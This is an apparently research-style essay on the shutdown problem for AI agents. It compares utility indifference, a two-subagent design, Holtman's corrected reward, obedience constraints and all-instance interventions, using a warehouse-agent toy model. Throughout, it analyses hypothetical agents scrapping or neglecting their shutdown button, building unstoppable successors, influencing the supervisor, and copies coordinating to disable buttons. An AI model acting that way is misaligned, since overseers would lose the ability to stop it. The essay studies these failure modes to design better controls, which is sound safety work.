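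These problems grow with the number of subagents. If people can press the button at any of ten moments, the proposal calls for eleven subagents, one for each possible time of the first press and one for no press. Richer instructions would require far more, because each possible sequence of instructions gets its own subagent. If each of 100 subagents had an independent 5 percent chance of vetoing a given action, the action would pass only about 0.6 percent of the time. The commenter who raised this concern doubted that the method would extend to controlling an agent in detail, but thought it could plausibly solve the shutdown problem.

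## The removal problem: whether the agent keeps its button and builds obedient successors

An agent that plans as if someone had set its button from outside has no reason to press the button or block it. It may also have no reason to keep the button working, because it plans as if upkeep had no effect on the button's state. The removal problem is that such an agent could obey every press that reaches it and still escape control by scrapping the button or handing its work to machines that have none.

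An agent could destroy the button, cut the signal so that a press never reaches it, or build successors that ignore the signal. Successors are other agents or machines that carry on its work. Soares and colleagues' informal description of corrigibility covers all three cases, since a corrigible agent repairs broken safety measures, or at least reports them, and creates only corrigible agents. But of the three, their five formal requirements mention only successors. An agent that lets its button fail through neglect can still meet the second requirement, because it has not tried to prevent a press. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Koen Holtman adds a sixth requirement, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need for a minimally successful shutdown.

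### Why an indifferent agent won't pay for obedient machinery

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra effort, it could make the machines halt safely whenever someone presses the button, but under utility indifference it won't make that effort.

Suppose the warehouse agent is writing software for a fleet of forklifts. A night's work is worth 10 with forklifts that ignore the button. Forklifts that stop safely need an extra test, which lowers the value to 9.9. If someone presses the button, U_S is 0 when everything stops and −1,000 when the forklifts drive on with nobody in charge. The correction is the agent's expected U_N without a press minus its expected U_S after one.

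| Forklifts | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press | Value without a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the button | −1,000 | 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop safely | 0 | 9.9 − 0 = 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The agent builds the forklifts that ignore the button. It would do so even if U_S assigned runaway forklifts a utility of −1,000,000, because the correction would increase to offset it.

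Theorem 6 in the paper by Soares and colleagues is the general result. Let v_N(a) be the U_N that the agent expects from first action a if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a) the U_S it expects if somebody does. Take two first actions, a and b, where a is better for normal work by ε = v_N(a) − v_N(b) > 0, and b is better for shutdown by δ = v_S(b) − v_S(a) > 0. The agent prefers a, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is, because it ranks its first actions by v_N alone (Theorem 4).

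Soares and colleagues expect this fault to be harder to fix than the outcome-pump problem. Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly like a U_N-maximiser, which saves resources wherever it can. The tension between building obedient successors and maximising U_N therefore remains until the designers decide how much obedience is worth. They can't give obedience absolute priority, because the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

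Designs that make the agent plan for both states of the button do give it a reason to build obedient successors. An agent that adds E(U_N | do(no press)) and E(U_S | do(press)) values the runaway forklifts at 10 − 1,000 = −990 and the obedient ones at 9.9, so it runs the test. But the strength of that reason depends on the scale of U_S. Suppose the obedient forklifts still have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing to stop, and more testing would cut this to one in a million. If a failure counts as −1,000, the extra testing is worth about 1 unit, and the agent would give up a tenth of the night's work for it. At −1,000,000, the testing is worth about 1,000 units, and the agent would give up the whole night's work.

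### What the shutdown subagent would veto

In the design with two subagents, the shutdown subagent vetoes forklifts that ignore the button, because it expects −1,000 from them and 0 from the default of doing nothing. It does not veto forklifts that stop. The design therefore avoids the failure in Theorem 6.

The veto covers only what U_S measures. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* gives the example of a car factory whose shutdown reward penalises new petrol cars. A sub-agent that makes only petrol engines never completes a car, so the main agent has no reason to make sure that anyone can stop the sub-agent. A shutdown subagent with the same reward would not veto the engine-making sub-agent either.

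The veto doesn't protect the button either. Wentworth confirmed to a commenter that the shutdown subagent would not object to removing the button. That subagent supposes that the button goes down whatever has happened to it. The normal-work subagent supposes that the button stays up, so it doesn't need to remove the button. The button is therefore safe only while nobody gains from removing it. If the agent could turn the button's housing into a spare part that raised the night's work from 10 to 10.1, the normal-work subagent would propose this and the shutdown subagent would not veto it. Wentworth also acknowledges that the agent wouldn't particularly care if one of its actions killed the operators as a side effect.

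Another commenter pointed out that once the subagents have settled their bet with the button still up, the agent is a plain U_N-maximiser and would have a reason to destroy the button if people could still press it. This doesn't matter in the basic model, because people get only one chance to press. In the version where the button can be pressed at many different times, the subagents for later times keep their vetoes. They would still block runaway forklifts, but they wouldn't stop the agent from destroying the button.

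### Which link the agent sets

These results depend on setting the button rather than something before or after it. In the warehouse, the supervisor decides to stop the agent and presses the button, a wire carries the signal to the agent's receiver, and the agent passes the order on to the forklifts. When the agent intervenes on one link in this chain, the supposition changes everything after that link and nothing before it. The shutdown subagent therefore has a reason to protect only the later links, because its supposed command still has to pass through them.

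Suppose the agent could gain 0.1 units of normal work by scrapping the button, by stripping the wire for copper, or by skipping the forklifts' safety test. The table shows which of these the shutdown subagent would veto.

| Link that the agent sets | Scrapping the button | Stripping the wire | Forklifts that ignore the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's decision | Veto | Veto | Veto |
| The button | No veto | Veto | Veto |
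| The signal received | No veto | No veto | Veto |

In the top row, the shutdown subagent supposes that the supervisor decides to stop the agent. If the button has been removed, her decision has no effect and the forklifts keep driving, so the subagent wants to keep the button. In the middle row, it supposes that the button has already been pressed, and only the wire and the forklifts can still fail. In the bottom row, it supposes that the order has already arrived.

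The supervisor's decision is the best of these three links to intervene on. Carey and Everitt do much the same in causal indifference, where the agent intervenes on the person's request. They prove that utility indifference produces obedience only under several assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did at the first step. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient plan exists, because the agent then has a reason to keep that plan available.

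Setting the decision also gives both subagents a reason to keep the relay accurate. If the button sometimes sticks, the shutdown subagent expects some of its supposed commands to be lost, so it would spend resources on a repair. If passing trolleys sometimes knock the button, the normal-work subagent would spend resources on a guard rail. Neither can rig the button in its own favour, because the other would veto it.

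The supervisor's camera is still unprotected, since it comes before her decision. Designers could go back another link and set what she sees. The shutdown subagent would then suppose that she sees an accident, and the normal-work subagent that she sees nothing wrong. This gives the shutdown subagent a reason to keep her willing to press the button after an accident. But the agent can now gain by influencing her decision. If she presses the button on one night in twenty just to close early, the normal-work subagent gains 0.5 units by talking her out of it, and the shutdown subagent loses nothing because it is planning for accidents. Setting an earlier link protects more of the equipment but gives the agent more reason to influence the supervisor.

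Engineers can also protect the signal with cryptography, whichever link the agent sets. Holtman suggests an operations centre that keeps sending the agent messages, signed with a secret key, that permit it to carry on. The agent treats a missing message as a button press, so cutting the wire shuts it down. To avoid shutdown, it would have to forge the messages by cracking the encryption or stealing the key, and the designers can make both difficult.

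### Copies without a receiver

The same analysis helps with an objection about copies. A commenter argued that even if the subagents are certain about the button, they are not certain about the signal that reports its state, so they might tamper with the signal. Designers could make the subagents take the signal for granted. But then the agent would leave the part that transmits the signal out of its copies, because it expects the signal to arrive anyway, and the button would have no effect on them.

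Wentworth replied that the agent may copy itself freely, as long as the copies respect the button. He thought the agent would interfere with the signal only to make it more accurate, because each subagent supposes that the button will be in the state it wants and so wants the reading to be correct.

Suppose giving each copy a receiver uses 0.1 units of work. If the agent sets the button, the shutdown subagent expects a copy without a receiver to miss the press and carry on, so it vetoes leaving the receiver out, and Wentworth is right about his own design. If the agent instead sets the signal received, both for itself and for every copy, the shutdown subagent expects even a copy without a receiver to get the order. It then allows the agent to leave the receiver out, so the commenter is right about this version.

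A worse option is for the agent to set only the signal that it receives itself. The copy's orders then still depend on the real button. The shutdown subagent supposes that the original has been ordered to stop, but expects the copy to carry on unless someone really presses the button, so it has a reason to get the button pressed. The normal-work subagent supposes that the original has no such order, but a real press would still stop the copy, so it has a reason to block the button. The intervention was supposed to remove exactly these motives. They disappear if the copy takes its orders only from the original, because those orders then depend on the signal that the agent sets. But the copy would then be out of control if the original broke down.

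### The dispute over Holtman's design

Another commenter told Wentworth that Holtman had already solved the shutdown problem in 2019. Holtman's design is a form of utility indifference for an agent that takes many steps. When the button is pressed, the design calculates the correction by subtracting the shutdown reward the agent could still earn from the normal reward it could still earn. Holtman tests the design in a simulated car factory, where a new petrol car counts as 2 before the press and −2 after it, and an electric car always counts as 1.

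Holtman proves that the agent has a reason to preserve its own shutdown reward function. Suppose that after a press, an unaltered agent could earn 10 under the shutdown reward, while one with an altered function would earn 4. The correction subtracts 10 in both cases, because it is based on what an agent with the original function could earn. The alteration would therefore leave the agent with 6 less if someone pressed the button.

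The agent can still give up its safety features if offered enough in return. In one simulation, it refuses to delete its correction for four extra petrol cars but agrees for six. A penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function raises the number of cars needed to just over 5,000.

Machinery has no such protection. If damage to the factory cuts what any agent could earn under the shutdown reward from 10 to 4, the correction subtracts 4 instead of 10, and the agent loses nothing. In the simulations, some process will disable the electric-car line at the tenth step unless the agent gives up one car at the third step to prevent it. With the correction alone, the agent doesn't give up the car, and it later stands idle. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 at every step where the shutdown reward still available is below a minimum, which is 5 in the simulations. With this penalty, the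 agent gives up the car.

Another simulation tests whether the agent builds obedient successors. The agent can build a second petrol-car line run by a sub-agent. There are two versions of the line, which cost the same. One stops when the main agent sends it a signal, and the other never stops. With the correction alone, the agent is indifferent between them, and with the penalty it builds the one that stops. Indifference is a failure because the agent would choose the unstoppable line if it were slightly cheaper.

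Wentworth, who had spent about an hour on the paper, went further and argued that the agent would actively prefer unstoppable successors, because until someone presses the button it plans as if it will maximise the normal reward for ever. When the commenter pointed to the simulation and asked for a counterexample, Wentworth described a choice between two machines. One makes a petrol car at every step for ever, and the other makes petrol cars until someone presses the button and then switches to electric cars. After building one of them, the agent has no more choices to make.

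Holtman and Wentworth each seem to be right about their own example, because the successors learn about the press in different ways. Holtman's correction is calculated as if the agent carried on with normal work after the press, but with the button still down. Wentworth's second machine responds to the button itself, so it makes electric cars in this imagined future too. The simulations discount each step by a factor of 0.9, so one electric car per step for ever is worth 10 and one petrol car per step is worth 20, and the agent prefers the machine that never switches. In Holtman's simulation, the sub-agent waits for a signal from the main agent. The main agent in the imagined future is still doing normal work and never sends the signal, so both lines make petrol cars for ever and are worth the same.

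Wentworth's example appears to fail against the version with the penalty, though he expected, with less confidence, that it would work there too. After a press, the machine that keeps making petrol cars brings in −20 under the shutdown reward. This is below the minimum of 5, so the agent expects a penalty of 10,000 at every imagined step. The machine that switches brings in 10, so there is no penalty.

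But the penalty guarantees only a minimum. Suppose the agent also runs a main line that could make ten electric cars per step after a press, worth 100 in all. If it adds Wentworth's petrol machine, the total is still 80, far above 5, so there is no penalty and the agent again prefers the machine that ignores the button.

Wentworth also complained that the paper adds one narrow patch after another, which seems fair given this example and the engine line. For sub-agents like the engine line, Holtman relies partly on the expectation that a capable agent will have reason to keep control of its helpers, since it may need to give them different work later. That is plausible, but even if the agent can redirect a helper, the supervisor may not be able to stop it.

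### Obedience as a condition

Designers could also require obedience directly, without relying on the agent to plan as if something were set. Carey and Everitt define three conditions on how an agent behaves:

- Obedience: if the person requests shutdown, the agent and all its subagents certainly shut down. In symbols, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is the request and S = 0 is shutdown.
- Vigilance: the agent makes sure that the person requests shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, she would expect to be better off with the agent stopped.
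- Caution: shutting down at any time would leave the person with an expected utility of at least 0, the neutral level.

An agent that meets all three conditions gives the person an expected utility of at least 0. The caution condition is included because an agent might make itself indispensable. If half the town's medicine would spoil whenever the warehouse agent stopped, a vigilant supervisor might never ask it to stop.

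Obedience rules out all three kinds of removal, because a missing button, a cut wire or a runaway forklift would each prevent a request from causing a shutdown. The intervention in the definition is essential, as a weaker form described by Carey and Everitt shows. That form requires only that the agent never ignores a request that someone actually makes. An agent could scrap its button and still meet this condition by making sure that nobody ever wanted to stop it.

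The conditions allow some manipulation. In one of Carey and Everitt's examples, an agent cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more computing power. She may still be better off with the agent running, so being vigilant does not require her to stop it.

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises a reward subject to the three conditions. Vigilance and caution refer to the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt admit that a designer who had this function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Obedience doesn't require this function, only a model of cause and effect and a definition of shutdown that includes work the agent has passed on to others.

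A designer worried mainly about removal could therefore require only obedience. No real machine stops with probability exactly 1, so the constraint would need a threshold, such as 99.9 percent. The warehouse agent would test its forklifts until they reached the threshold and then go back to sorting parcels. The threshold would determine how much effort the agent should put into obedience, which Soares and colleagues left open, but someone would still have to choose the threshold. The constraint wouldn't stop the agent from covering the supervisor's camera, because a request she never makes doesn't count against obedience.

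### Incomplete preferences and ranked objectives

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley proposes changing the agent's preferences so that it prefers some runs to others of the same length but has no preference between runs of different lengths. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. It therefore won't give anything up to postpone its own shutdown.

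By the same reasoning, the agent won't give up any work to maintain its button. If maintaining the button means doing 0.1 fewer units of work in runs of every length, the agent lets it break down, and if removing the button means doing 0.1 more, the agent removes it.

Whether the agent prefers successors that obey the button depends on when a run ends. If it ends when the agent itself stops, an agent that shuts down at midnight would rather leave behind forklifts that ignore the button and sort parcels until morning, as long as its utility function counts those parcels. If the run lasts until the final successor stops, forklifts that ignore the button only make long runs more likely, and the agent disregards that effect. It would still choose them to save 0.1 units on the safety test, as in Theorem 6. People could use this to encourage obedience. Holtman suggests arranging the market for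 components so that sub-agents with a stop function always cost less to build.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) ranks the agent's objectives, placing deference to people and access to the off switch above the task. No number of parcels could then justify scrapping the button or stripping the wire, and the agent would maintain both. The ranking also rules out runaway forklifts if the higher objectives cover the machines the agent builds as well as the agent itself. But a strict ranking could again make the agent pursue obedience to the exclusion of its task. If one more test always makes the button slightly more reliable, and reliability always comes first, the agent never sorts any parcels. A ranking therefore needs to specify how much reliability is enough, just as an obedience constraint does.

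## Setting every instance of the button at once

If an agent plans as if someone had set its button, it holds fixed everything the button doesn't cause, including existing forecasts about the button, simulated buttons in test environments, and the buttons of the agent's copies. If its plans depend on any of these, it can make the same kind of mistake as a CDT player in Newcomb's problem. An all-instance intervention is meant to prevent this by having the agent suppose that the button and every simulation or prediction of it are in the same state.

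### The 2024 exchange

The idea comes from the comments on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, the post that divides the agent into a normal-work subagent and a shutdown subagent. A commenter recalled earlier work on an agent that assigned probability 0 to its button being pressed and used the button as an outcome pump, and asked whether the new design had the same fault. Wentworth answered that it doesn't. An outcome pump needs a mechanism that presses the button when something goes wrong, and a subagent that intervenes on the button plans as if no such mechanism existed. He described the fault as a problem with evidential reasoning that causal reasoning avoids.

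Wentworth added that the design therefore probably has CDT's usual faults, for example in Newcomb-like problems. He wrote that the way to handle them is "presumably" an FDT-style approach of "counterfacting over all simulated instances of the shutdown button", which means planning with a supposition about all of those instances.

This suggestion has no formula or example, and nobody appears to have developed it since. Later work on shutdown took other approaches. *Corrigibility Transformation* alters whatever goal an agent has so that the agent accepts updates. Thorstad replaces the button with a more general shutdown request, which people might make in some other way.

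One way to fill in the idea is to use the distinction that Yudkowsky and Soares draw between a type and its tokens. The word "button" is one type, and each printed occurrence of it is a token. A CDT agent intervenes on a token, its own physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the type. If B is the real button and B₁ to Bₙ are its other instances, the normal-work subagent would maximise

E(U_N | do(B = up, B₁ = up, ..., Bₙ = up)),

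and the shutdown subagent would maximise E(U_S) with every instance set to "down".

The designers still have to decide what counts as an instance of the button. In a list version, they write down the buttons and forecasts they want the agent to set. In a function version, the agent intervenes on the process that determines whether the button is pressed, such as the supervisor's judgement, and changes whatever depends on that process. The function version is closer to FDT, in which an agent imagines changes in "all and only those things that subjunctively depend" on its decision procedure.

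The choice of which buttons to set is separate from the choice of decision theory. An agent that uses either CDT or FDT for its own acts can set one button or all of them.

### A supplier who foresees the press

Suppose the warehouse agent can prepare for a large order by requesting packing material from a supplier. The supplier always foresees whether anyone will press the button that night, and delivers only if nobody will. The chance of a press is 0.8. Preparing is worth 10 with the material and 0 without it, and a safe job that needs no material is worth 4.

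If the normal-work subagent sets only the real button to "up", the supplier's forecast doesn't change, because the button doesn't cause it. The chance of a delivery is then 0.2, so preparing is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the subagent chooses the safe job. If it also sets the forecast to "no press", the delivery is certain and preparing is worth 10.

The material arrives on every night when the button stays up, so 10 is the right value for preparing on those nights. The single-button calculation puts 80 percent of its weight on nights when the supplier foresees a press but the button stays up, which never happens. If U_S rates the two jobs equally after a press, only the unpressed nights affect which job is better. Preparing then averages 2, because it yields 10 on one night in five, while the safe job averages 0.8.

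The supplier doesn't have to be infallible. If she is right 90 percent of the time whether or not the button is pressed, the overall chance of a delivery is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. The single-button calculation then gives preparing a value of 2.6, while the all-instance calculation gives it 9, which is the average value of preparing on nights when the button isn't pressed.

The shutdown subagent can make the opposite mistake. Suppose a pallet of material left in an aisle during a shutdown counts as −5 under U_S, and the safe job is the default action. If the shutdown subagent sets only the real button to "down", it still expects a delivery with probability 0.2. Preparing then has an expected U_S of −1, so the subagent vetoes it. If it also sets the forecast to "press", it expects no delivery and doesn't veto preparing. The veto prevents nothing, because the infallible supplier never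 delivers a pallet on a night when the button is pressed.

The comparison with FDT is imperfect because the subagent doesn't choose the button's state. An FDT player imagines a different prediction because she can choose what her function returns. The subagent sets the forecast to no press because U_N counts only on nights when the button stays up, and on those nights the supplier foresaw no press.

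That reason would also support conditioning on "no press", which also gives preparing a value of 10. Conditioning is harmless here because preparing doesn't affect which nights have a press. In the coin example, building the arm does affect which nights have a press, so conditioning makes the arm look lucky. An all-instance intervention should therefore agree with conditioning about the supplier and with the single-button intervention about the coin. FDT likewise agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem and with CDT on the smoking lesion.

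But the all-instance intervention recovers only part of what the single-button intervention loses. Suppose there is no forecast, but snow closes the roads on four nights in five. The snow stops deliveries and also leads the supervisor to press the button. The material still arrives every night the button isn't pressed. Snow is neither a simulation nor a prediction of the button, so the agent leaves the probability of snow at 0.8, values preparing at 2 and chooses the safe job.

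### Two copies with a button each

Two copies of the warehouse agent run two warehouses, each with its own button, and both copies value the total work done. A copy does 10 units of work if its button stays up and 0 if someone presses it. Interfering with its button reduces the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.1, but subtracts 1 unit from the total whether or not a press follows. The table shows how a copy's normal-work subagent values its options.

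| Decision theory | Buttons set to "up" | Leave the button alone | Interfere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Its own | 10 + the other copy's yield | 9 + the other copy's yield |
| FDT | Its own | 15 | 17 |
| CDT | Both | 10 + the other copy's yield | 9 + the other copy's yield |
| FDT | Both | 20 | 18 |

A CDT copy treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so interfering only loses it one unit. An FDT copy expects the other to do as it does. If it sets only its own button, leaving the buttons alone is worth 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 15. If both interfere, it expects 9 from itself and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 from the other copy, for a total of 17, so it interferes. If it sets both buttons, interfering loses 2 units and gains nothing, so it leaves them alone.

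FDT makes it easier for the copies to cooperate, in this case against their supervisors. The incentive to interfere grows with the number of copies. With 100 copies, an FDT copy that sets only its own button assigns a value of 10 + 99 × 5 = 505 to leaving the buttons alone and 9 + 99 × 8 = 801 to interfering. If it sets all 100 buttons, the values are 1,000 for leaving them alone and 900 for interfering. The incentive also disappears if each copy cares only about its own work, because leaving the button alone is then worth 10 and interfering 9.

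A CDT copy leaves its own button alone but may interfere with the other copy's. If it could do so by giving up 1 unit, it would raise the other copy's expected yield from 5 to 9. Setting both buttons removes this incentive too, so the suggestion is useful even for an agent that doesn't follow FDT.

In the two-subagent design, the shutdown subagent can veto interference with the buttons. Suppose U_S gives one point for each copy that stops, and an FDT copy's shutdown subagent sets only its own button to "down". It expects 1.5 points if the copies leave the buttons alone and 1.1 if they interfere, so it vetoes interference if leaving the buttons alone is the default.

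But the subagents can bargain. The normal-work subagent gains 2 units from interference, so it could offer to have each copy spend half a unit on safety tests. If the shutdown subagent values the tests at more than the 0.4 points it would lose, both subagents prefer this deal to the default. The veto forces the normal-work subagent to offer something in return for interference, but that subagent still has a reason to interfere. If U_S counts only the copy's own shutdown, the shutdown subagent has no reason to use its veto.

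When the subagents set both buttons, the shutdown subagent expects 2 points whether or not the copies interfere, so it has no reason to veto interference. No veto is needed, because the normal-work subagent would lose 2 units by interfering and so won't propose it.

Another argument for setting both buttons is that outsiders can exploit subsystems that make their suppositions about different variables. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* mentions this as the kind of thing Abram Demski would say. Suppose a dealer trades tickets that pay 1 unit of U_N if the first copy's button stays up. If both copies use CDT and set only their own buttons, the first copy values a ticket at 1 and would buy it for 0.9, while the second values it at 0.5 and would sell it for 0.6. The dealer buys from the second copy, sells to the first, and keeps 0.3 whatever happens to the button. If both copies set both buttons,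 they agree that the ticket is worth 1, so the dealer can't profit this way.

Whether the two buttons are instances of the same thing depends on who presses them. If one supervisor watches both warehouses and applies the same standards, her judgement links the buttons. If two supervisors press them for unrelated reasons, the function version leaves the other button's chance of a press at 0.5, and an FDT copy interferes. The list version can still include both buttons, but the copies will then rely on each other too much. Suppose they could swap their separate jobs for a joint job worth 24 if both keep running and 0 otherwise. With both buttons set to "up", the joint job looks better, at 24 against 20. But when one copy's button stays up, the other's stays up only half the time, so the joint job is worth 12 and the separate jobs are worth 15. Losing 3 units seems better than having agents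 that work together to disable their buttons.

### Whether the outcome pump stays closed

The single-button intervention gives the agent no reason to build the arm that presses the button on tails. The all-instance intervention has the same result, but only if setting the instances doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the button's inputs, which are the events that determine whether the button goes down.

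With the arm in place, the input is the coin. If the agent sets the button and a forecast of the button to "up", the coin stays fair and the arm is worth 5, the same as watching. But the coin now predicts the button perfectly, so if the designers count anything that reliably matches the button as an instance, the agent also sets the coin to heads, and the arm is worth 10. The list of instances must therefore exclude the button's causes, however well they predict it. If a forecaster looks at the coin before making her announcement, the agent has to imagine that she sees tails and still announces "no press".

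FDT's usual formula gives this result because it uses an intervention. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent conditions on its function's output. They don't use it, because nobody has defined conditional probabilities that work with false logical sentences. Conditioning on the button in a similar way would bring back the outcome pump, since an agent that learns that the rule "press on tails" returned "no press" also learns that the coin landed heads.

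The function version has a further weakness when the input is itself a calculation. Suppose the warehouse's routing program is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and a long check would settle which. The night's work is worth 10 with a sound program and 0 with a faulty one. The agent can build an arm that runs the check and presses the button if the result is "fault", which makes the button depend on the same function as the check. If the agent supposes that this function returns the result that leaves the button up, it also supposes that the program is sound, so building the arm is worth 10. Under a single-button intervention, the program is still equally likely to be faulty or sound, so building the arm is worth 5. In this case, the function version creates an outcome pump that the single-button intervention avoids.

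The fix is to treat the result of the check as an input and set only the last step, from the result to the press. This requires the agent's graph to have separate variables for the check and the press, even though the arm makes them agree. If the agent draws its own graph, any arm that its method misclassifies will appear to be worth 10, so the agent has a reason to build such an arm.

FDT agents and subagents also differ in what they know about the inputs. An FDT agent knows its own observations and can set its function's output for those observations alone. A subagent planning the night's work doesn't yet know whether the supervisor will see an accident. One solution is for the subagent to set the supervisor's whole policy, a rule that gives an act for each possible observation. The normal-work subagent would then suppose that the supervisor wouldn't press the button, whatever she saw.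 Yudkowsky and Soares likewise prefer a formulation of FDT in which agents choose among policies.

This supposition could have side effects. An inspector might study the supervisor and close the warehouse if she finds that the supervisor wouldn't stop the agent after an accident. The real supervisor would stop it, so the warehouse stays open. But the inspector's forecast is an instance of the button, so the normal-work subagent supposes that she expects no press after an accident and closes the warehouse. It would give up almost all of the night's 10 units of work to keep her away. An agent that set only the real button would have no reason to do this. The agent could instead set only the supervisor's response to what the supervisor actually sees on each possible night. The inspector would then be a problem only on the nights with an accident.

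### Bets on simulated buttons

An agent that sets every instance of the button makes bad bets on its own button and on anything wired to a simulated one. Suppose the forklifts' charging station locks whenever a test button in the developers' laboratory is pressed, and a script presses that button on 80 percent of nights, regardless of what happens in the warehouse. Preparing for the large order is worth 10 if the station is open and 0 if it is locked, and the safe job is worth 4.

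The numbers are the same as for the supplier, but now the single-button calculation is correct. It gives preparing a value of 2, so the agent chooses the safe job. If the designers put the test button on the list, the agent values preparing at 10 and chooses to prepare.

The two cases differ in how often the other instance is up when the real button is up. If that share is m, preparing is worth 10m on unpressed nights. For the infallible supplier m is 1, and for the scripted test button it is 0.2. If m were 0.7, the correct value would be 7, and neither kind of intervention would give it. The agent could instead assign a probability q to the other instance following the supervisor's judgement, as FDT agents can with near copies. If the other instance is otherwise up on one night in five, preparing is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), and the agent prepares if q is more than one quarter.

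Simulations also take little compute, so they allow many more bets. A dealer could set up 1,000 test buttons with a script that always presses them, and sell a ticket for each that pays 1 unit if its button stays up. An agent that sets them all to "up" would buy every ticket at 0.9 units and lose 900 units. The designers could remove a test button from the list once the agent has seen its state, but this would only stop bets on finished tests, not on future ones.

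*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* describes a conflict between being indifferent to a button and making good bets. If the agent has to be indifferent to the test buttons too, it faces this conflict for each of them, which is a good reason to keep the list short.

### Keeping the buttons within reach

Setting more buttons doesn't give the agent a reason to keep any of them working. A commenter on *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* described how the two subagents could end up wanting to keep the button in a high-security vault, surrounded by sensors and with no people near it. Both have bet heavily on the button's state, so they want an accurate reading of it, and they expect people to affect it only by getting in the way, such as by cutting a wire or standing between the button and the camera. An agent that set every instance could have the same reason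 to lock up the test buttons.

As with one button, the subagents avoid this if they set the supervisor's decision instead. The agent should treat the simulations the same way. If it set the decision in the real warehouse but the button in the simulations, it would have a reason to maintain the real button but not the simulated ones, and the simulations would be a poor guide to how it behaves in the warehouse.

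*stop button towards a causal solution* describes an objection to intervening on a person's wishes or decisions. In its example, an agent is preparing to kill everyone, so people want to shut it down. The agent locks the doors to its button because their wish has ordinary causes, and it cares only about wishes produced by an intervention.

The two-subagent design does better than this, because its agent responds to any press that gets through, whatever caused it. But the agent may still give too little weight to the circumstances in which people press the button. Suppose accidents happen on one night in 1,000 and the supervisor presses only after accidents. The agent could install a lock that blocks the button after an accident, and a failed shutdown counts as −1,000 under U_S. The shutdown subagent supposes that she decides to press on every night, including the 999 quiet ones. It therefore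 expects the lock to block one press in 1,000, an expected loss of 1 point. In reality, the lock would block every press she tried to make. The shutdown subagent would veto the lock if it got nothing in return, but would accept it in exchange for a concession worth more than 1 point. Adding simulated decisions to the list doesn't help, because the agent also supposes those without regard to their causes.

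### What the instances share

Unlike a calculator, a button computes almost nothing. If its function is "send a signal when pushed", it shares that function with every doorbell. If the agent supposes that this function returns "no signal", it is imagining that the supervisor pushes the button and nothing happens, and she might then pull the plug.

The supervisor's judgement behind the press is a better candidate. It fits Thorstad's shutdown request well, since she might act on the same judgement by pressing the button or telephoning the control room. The table shows how much different instances depend on her judgement.

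| Instance | What determines its state | Dependence on her judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Test button pressed by a script | The script | None |
| Forecast based on how often she has pressed before | Her record | Only on her past judgements |
| Forecast by someone who knows her reasons | A model of how she decides | Strong |
| Program trained to imitate her | Patterns in her past decisions | As far as it has learned her reasons |
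| Another supervisor's button, under the same rulebook | The rulebook and his own judgement | None, though both depend on the rulebook |

Wentworth's phrase "all simulated instances" covers the scripted test button, which the agent has the least reason to set. It doesn't clearly cover a forecast by someone who knows the supervisor, where the case for the suggestion is strongest. The function version handles both cases correctly. It would count the second supervisor's button as an instance only if the agent set the rulebook's instruction, which both supervisors follow, rather than one supervisor's judgement.

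Setting a person's judgement is easier in one respect than setting the output of the agent's own function, because it doesn't require supposing something mathematically false. The supervisor could, without contradiction, have looked at the camera a moment later and decided not to press. But if an automatic monitor presses the button by running a fixed program, an agent with access to the monitor's code might prove that it will press. The normal-work subagent would then have to suppose something it knew to be impossible.

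Engineers can also investigate the links by experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that Pearl explained how to work out causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence. For a human supervisor, causal experiments may be enough. If her employers change the rules about when she should press the button, forecasters who study how she decides should revise their forecasts, while a scripted test button will behave as before.

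People are less consistent than calculators. Suppose the supervisor presses the button after 60 percent of near misses, and chance determines which ones. Even a perfect simulation of her would vary by chance independently, so after the same near miss it would agree with her only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time. When she leaves the button up, the simulated supervisor does so with probability 0.4, but an agent that sets both to "up" treats that probability as 1. To justify setting the two buttons together, the agent needs to know how much of her decision depends on what she sees, as well as that the simulation is accurate.

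## Whether an agent that is predicted will obey

A supervisor who predicts what her agent will do has something like a copy of the agent in her mind. Soares and Levinstein describe Death, in the Death in Damascus problem, as running a copy of his victim before he chooses where to wait. Developers of AI systems may be in a similar position. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that programmers who often act on predictions about a system will put it in problems like Newcomb's. With a shutdown button, the obvious thing to predict is whether the agent will stop when someone presses the button. An FDT agent still takes that prediction into account after the press, which can make it more or less obedient than a CDT agent.

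### Paying the driver

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it promises to withdraw $1,000 there and pay her. She cannot enforce the promise, but she can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether the agent is lying. For the agent, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

Once a CDT agent reaches the city, it has nothing to gain by paying, so it keeps the money. An EDT agent does the same, because it already knows that it is safe. Both can foresee this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. An FDT agent pays, because a policy of paying costs it 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, compared with 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 for a policy of refusing.

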